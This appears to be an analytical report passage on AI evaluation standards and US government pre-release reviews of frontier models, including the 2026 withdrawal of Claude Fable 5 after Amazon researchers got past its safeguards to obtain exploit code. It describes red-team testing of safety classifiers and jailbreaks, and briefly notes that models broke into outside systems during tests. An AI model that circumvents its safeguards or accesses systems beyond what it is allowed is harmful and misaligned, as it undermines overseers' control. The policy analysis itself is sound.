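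Some disagreements about tests are disagreements about values. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which chatbot answers about mental health were harmful. More training sessions and clearer instructions may reduce such disagreement, but they can also hide a real difference of opinion behind one official answer. A committee that fixed a toxicity test today would be choosing whose judgement counts.

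Formal standards are not automatically fairer. Companies can afford to send more people to committee meetings, and large firms sometimes favour complicated standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on administration, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Abdu and Jacobs accept that making evaluations more like standards would not remove the politics.

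Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, but this order has problems too. The Orange Book set out detailed criteria before most of the products existed, and several of the systems it used as examples could not meet them. Another problem, which Abdu and Jacobs discuss less, is that an improvised test like RealToxicityPrompts may fill the gap while people wait for a standard.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if governments separate the goal from the method. A public process can decide early which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. Technical experts can then choose the test and replace it when they find a better one. Almost everyone agrees on the harm from biological weapons, so early measurement standards make sense there, though how much extra help an AI system may give a novice is still a political choice. People still disagree about what to measure for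 toxic language, so a precise standard would be premature.

### Expiry dates, versions and reviews

One developer in the interview study gives each published benchmark an expiry date, because AI companies will soon train models on the questions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar for results, because people find better prompts and tools after a model's release. A model that failed a hacking test in January might pass it in June. In both cases, someone has to act to keep the old test or result in use, rather than to remove it. This is the best defence against neglect, but only if a replacement is ready. Otherwise, regulators may have to use an expired test or go without one.

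Numbering a test's versions takes less work. Under the network's scheme, evaluators might change the number from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 after a major redesign, to 1.1.0 after a smaller addition and to 1.0.1 after fixing a mistake. Readers can then see which scores they can safely compare. However, the scheme does not make anyone improve the test, and the interview study suggests that most benchmarks would not be updated.

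Provisional specifications deal with the delay more directly. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for "common specifications", a back-up for when full standards are late. The proposal would also let companies use a committee's interim work to help show that they comply with the law. Together with other changes, this would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

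Temporary rules often influence the permanent ones. The US reactor cooling criteria of 1971 were interim. The final rule three years later kept the same standard accident, although public hearings had made the rule stricter. A provisional specification for AI therefore needs an end date and a chance for outsiders to challenge it before it becomes permanent.

Scheduled reviews have a poor record. The Orange Book provided for them, but its managers refused to revise the criteria. The NRC's staff sent proposed new limits for reactor fuel to the commissioners, who took eight years to return them. Paskov and colleagues suggested updating AI standards every twelve months, or sooner if a qualified expert raised an alarm. The expert alarms matter more than the yearly updates, because an event like the Hugging Face attack can make a test outdated overnight. A review also needs a consequence, such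 as the test losing its legal status if nobody renews it.

All these remedies require somebody to maintain a test after publishing it. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on who uses each benchmark and share it with the benchmark's developers. That would give developers a reason to continue, but not the money for new questions or expert graders. A government that accepts a benchmark as evidence of compliance could pay for its upkeep, since it would otherwise rely on a test that nobody has a duty to repair.

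## US government reviews of frontier models before release

A European standard takes an average of six years to develop, but a government that fears a new AI model may want to act within the same week. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release, although it had published no test for them to pass. It had been examining models before release since 2024 and was much more open about it at first.

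### Two joint tests in 2024

In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. Both developers took part voluntarily.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards resist attack. They say only that they had access for "a limited period". In that time they tried out the tests on practice tasks, corrected prompts and software that were limiting the model's performance, and then ran the full set. Many tests let the model act as an agent, with tools for running code and editing files.

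For biology, the US institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Claude did much worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

On many tasks, the institutes counted a model as successful if it solved the task in at least one of several attempts, because a real user can often check the result and try again. The number of attempts therefore matters a lot. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

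The institutes set no pass mark. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release", and acknowledged that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) kept much of the format for o1. That report also opens with a disclaimer, followed by identically titled sections on access, comparison models and agent design, but it adds a section on the limits of the results.

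The US institute did not have to publish any of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency and did not cover other frontier developers. But the testers gained more access to the models' defences over time. Anthropic gave them direct access to scores from its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, so they could refine their attacks.

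### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, President Trump responded to the new hacking risks with Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

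1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

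*Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes the order's 30 days as a period before general release. But the order counts them back from the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

This process covers fewer risks than the 2024 tests, because only a model's hacking ability determines whether it applies. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

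The order also gave the leading role to the NSA instead of NIST's institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Days later, according to reports that the Center for AI Safety cites, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The government has since renamed CAISI again. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

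### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. Anthropic released its next model on 9 June, in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

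On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

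The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

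Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that what Amazon extracted was not very dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence that the safeguards were sound, because a gap that lets through a harmless request might also let through a worse one. Anthropic says this gap exposed none of the model's unique hacking abilities. But as the Center for AI Safety points out, Anthropic had judged the version without strict safeguards too risky for public release. The government therefore had reason to worry about any way around those safeguards.

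Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought that highly of the old safeguards, it is unclear what standard Fable failed on 12 June and met on 30 June.

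### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that the government had asked for a limited start. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, describes the partners as vetted by the government, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI added that it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

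| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | GPT-5.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government examined | Abilities in three areas, and safeguards | Safeguards before release, then Amazon's report and the new classifier | OpenAI's plans and the model's capabilities |
| Effect on release | None | Withdrawal for 19 days | Limited release for at least 12 days |
| Criteria for the decision | No decision to make | Not public | Not public |
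| Main public account | The institutes' technical report | Anthropic's statements | OpenAI's announcement |

Most of what the public knows about both 2026 models comes from the company under review. Anthropic's account is detailed and may well be accurate, but it gives only one side of a dispute.

### A voluntary framework or a licence?

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK institute, which had tested Fable before release.

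Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, gives the fullest version of the argument that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. No single step created a licence, but together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers would find it hard to refuse a government request. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release.

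The administration says the framework is voluntary. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, and a White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve private companies' releases. But CNBC's story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites two people who said the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. Just Security, a legal site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would have stopped it immediately.

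Conner's description fits what happened in June and July, though two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system. The withdrawal also relied on export controls, a compulsory power separate from the framework. That separation doesn't make the framework much more voluntary, because the government can still use export controls against a company that declines.

A formal licence might suit developers better than a voluntary arrangement, because it would normally come with published conditions and a way to appeal. A company that has agreed to a request has little to challenge in court. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by judges. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) criticises the order for laying out a workable form of regulation but failing to make it mandatory.

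### What other developers can copy

Suppose the classified benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and the government restricts any model that solves more than 60. One developer's model solves 62 and gets a limited release. Another's solves 55 and is released directly to the public. A third developer sees only the two releases. Its own model solves 58 tasks on a test the developer designed, but the developer does not know the government's pass mark or whether the government allows one attempt per task or ten. The developer's safest choice is to show the government the model early and start with a limited release, even if the model does not need one.

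Developers can therefore copy the timing and the staged release without knowing what they are for. Companies had started the practice of staged release. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos through a group of partners called Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. The June order made "trusted partners" part of a government procedure, and GPT-5.6 went to such a group less than four weeks later.

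Secrecy also makes gaps in the criteria harder to correct. In the 1980s the evaluation centre for the Orange Book was part of the NSA too, but its criteria were public. Companies could dispute what the criteria meant, and Clark and Wilson could point out that they neglected improper changes to data. Public hearings likewise led to stricter reactor cooling criteria. If the new benchmark tests only single agents, for example, nobody outside the government and the companies that see the results can point out that it doesn't test hundreds of agents working together.

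Meanwhile, developers are writing criteria of their own. Anthropic noted after the withdrawal that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score one on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
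- How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same work. The proposal is useful because outsiders can criticise it. Anthropic hopes it will help form the basis of industry-wide rules, but if the government adopts it, companies will have written the test for judging failures of their own safeguards.

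AEI, a think tank that opposes government vetting, argues that standards practitioners refine through experience are less likely to "calcify" than a licensing regime. METR's rapid changes to its tests support this view. RealToxicityPrompts is a counterexample, because it became entrenched even though it also spread without a regulator.

### The case for secrecy and haste

A government has good reasons to keep some of a hacking test secret. Published tasks can end up in training data, and publishing tasks based on unfixed flaws in real systems would help attackers. The UK institute was already using private hacking tasks alongside public ones in 2024.

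These reasons for secrecy apply much more to the questions than to the rest of the test. The government could publish the list of risks, the number of tasks and attempts, the pass mark and the effort it puts into elicitation without revealing any tasks. A precise pass mark might tempt developers to aim just below it, which is some reason to withhold that too. Officials could then show the full test to independent experts with security clearances or to a congressional committee. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which may help the company under review but not its critics.

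The case for improvising is stronger. If Amazon's technique had unlocked everything Mythos could do, leaving Fable online for weeks while officials wrote a procedure would have been reckless. The government could also reverse a withdrawal, as it did within three weeks, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they use a transparent process based in law.

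Anthropic objected to the standard, warning that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The government has not applied such a rule to every model, so it presumably meant a narrower one. An emergency can excuse the government for sending a letter without reasons on 12 June, but it is a poor excuse for withholding the general criteria months later.

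### Auditors before standards

In September the administration tried a different approach, a nonbinding accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a White House task force to oversee the accord adopted its charter and told developers to report incidents. On 3 December, the task force agreed the first deadlines with the companies. The table follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), published three days later.

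| What each company agreed to | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

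One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible priority because models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. But unexpected access could also become a standard case that draws attention away from other dangers, like the large pipe break in reactor safety.

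More is publicly known about the deadlines than about the June framework, but the deadlines come in an awkward order. Anthropic and OpenAI already let outside evaluators look for dangers from inside the company, whereas auditors compare what a company does with a set of requirements. The auditors must be in place a month before the minimum standards, and those standards are internal to each company, so two auditors could approve very different safeguards. Stan notes that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work.

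A short delay would do little harm if the companies used it to agree on and publish common minimum standards. Without them, the first auditors will have to improvise much of what an AI safety audit contains. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and its auditors will probably begin with whatever methods the first auditors used.
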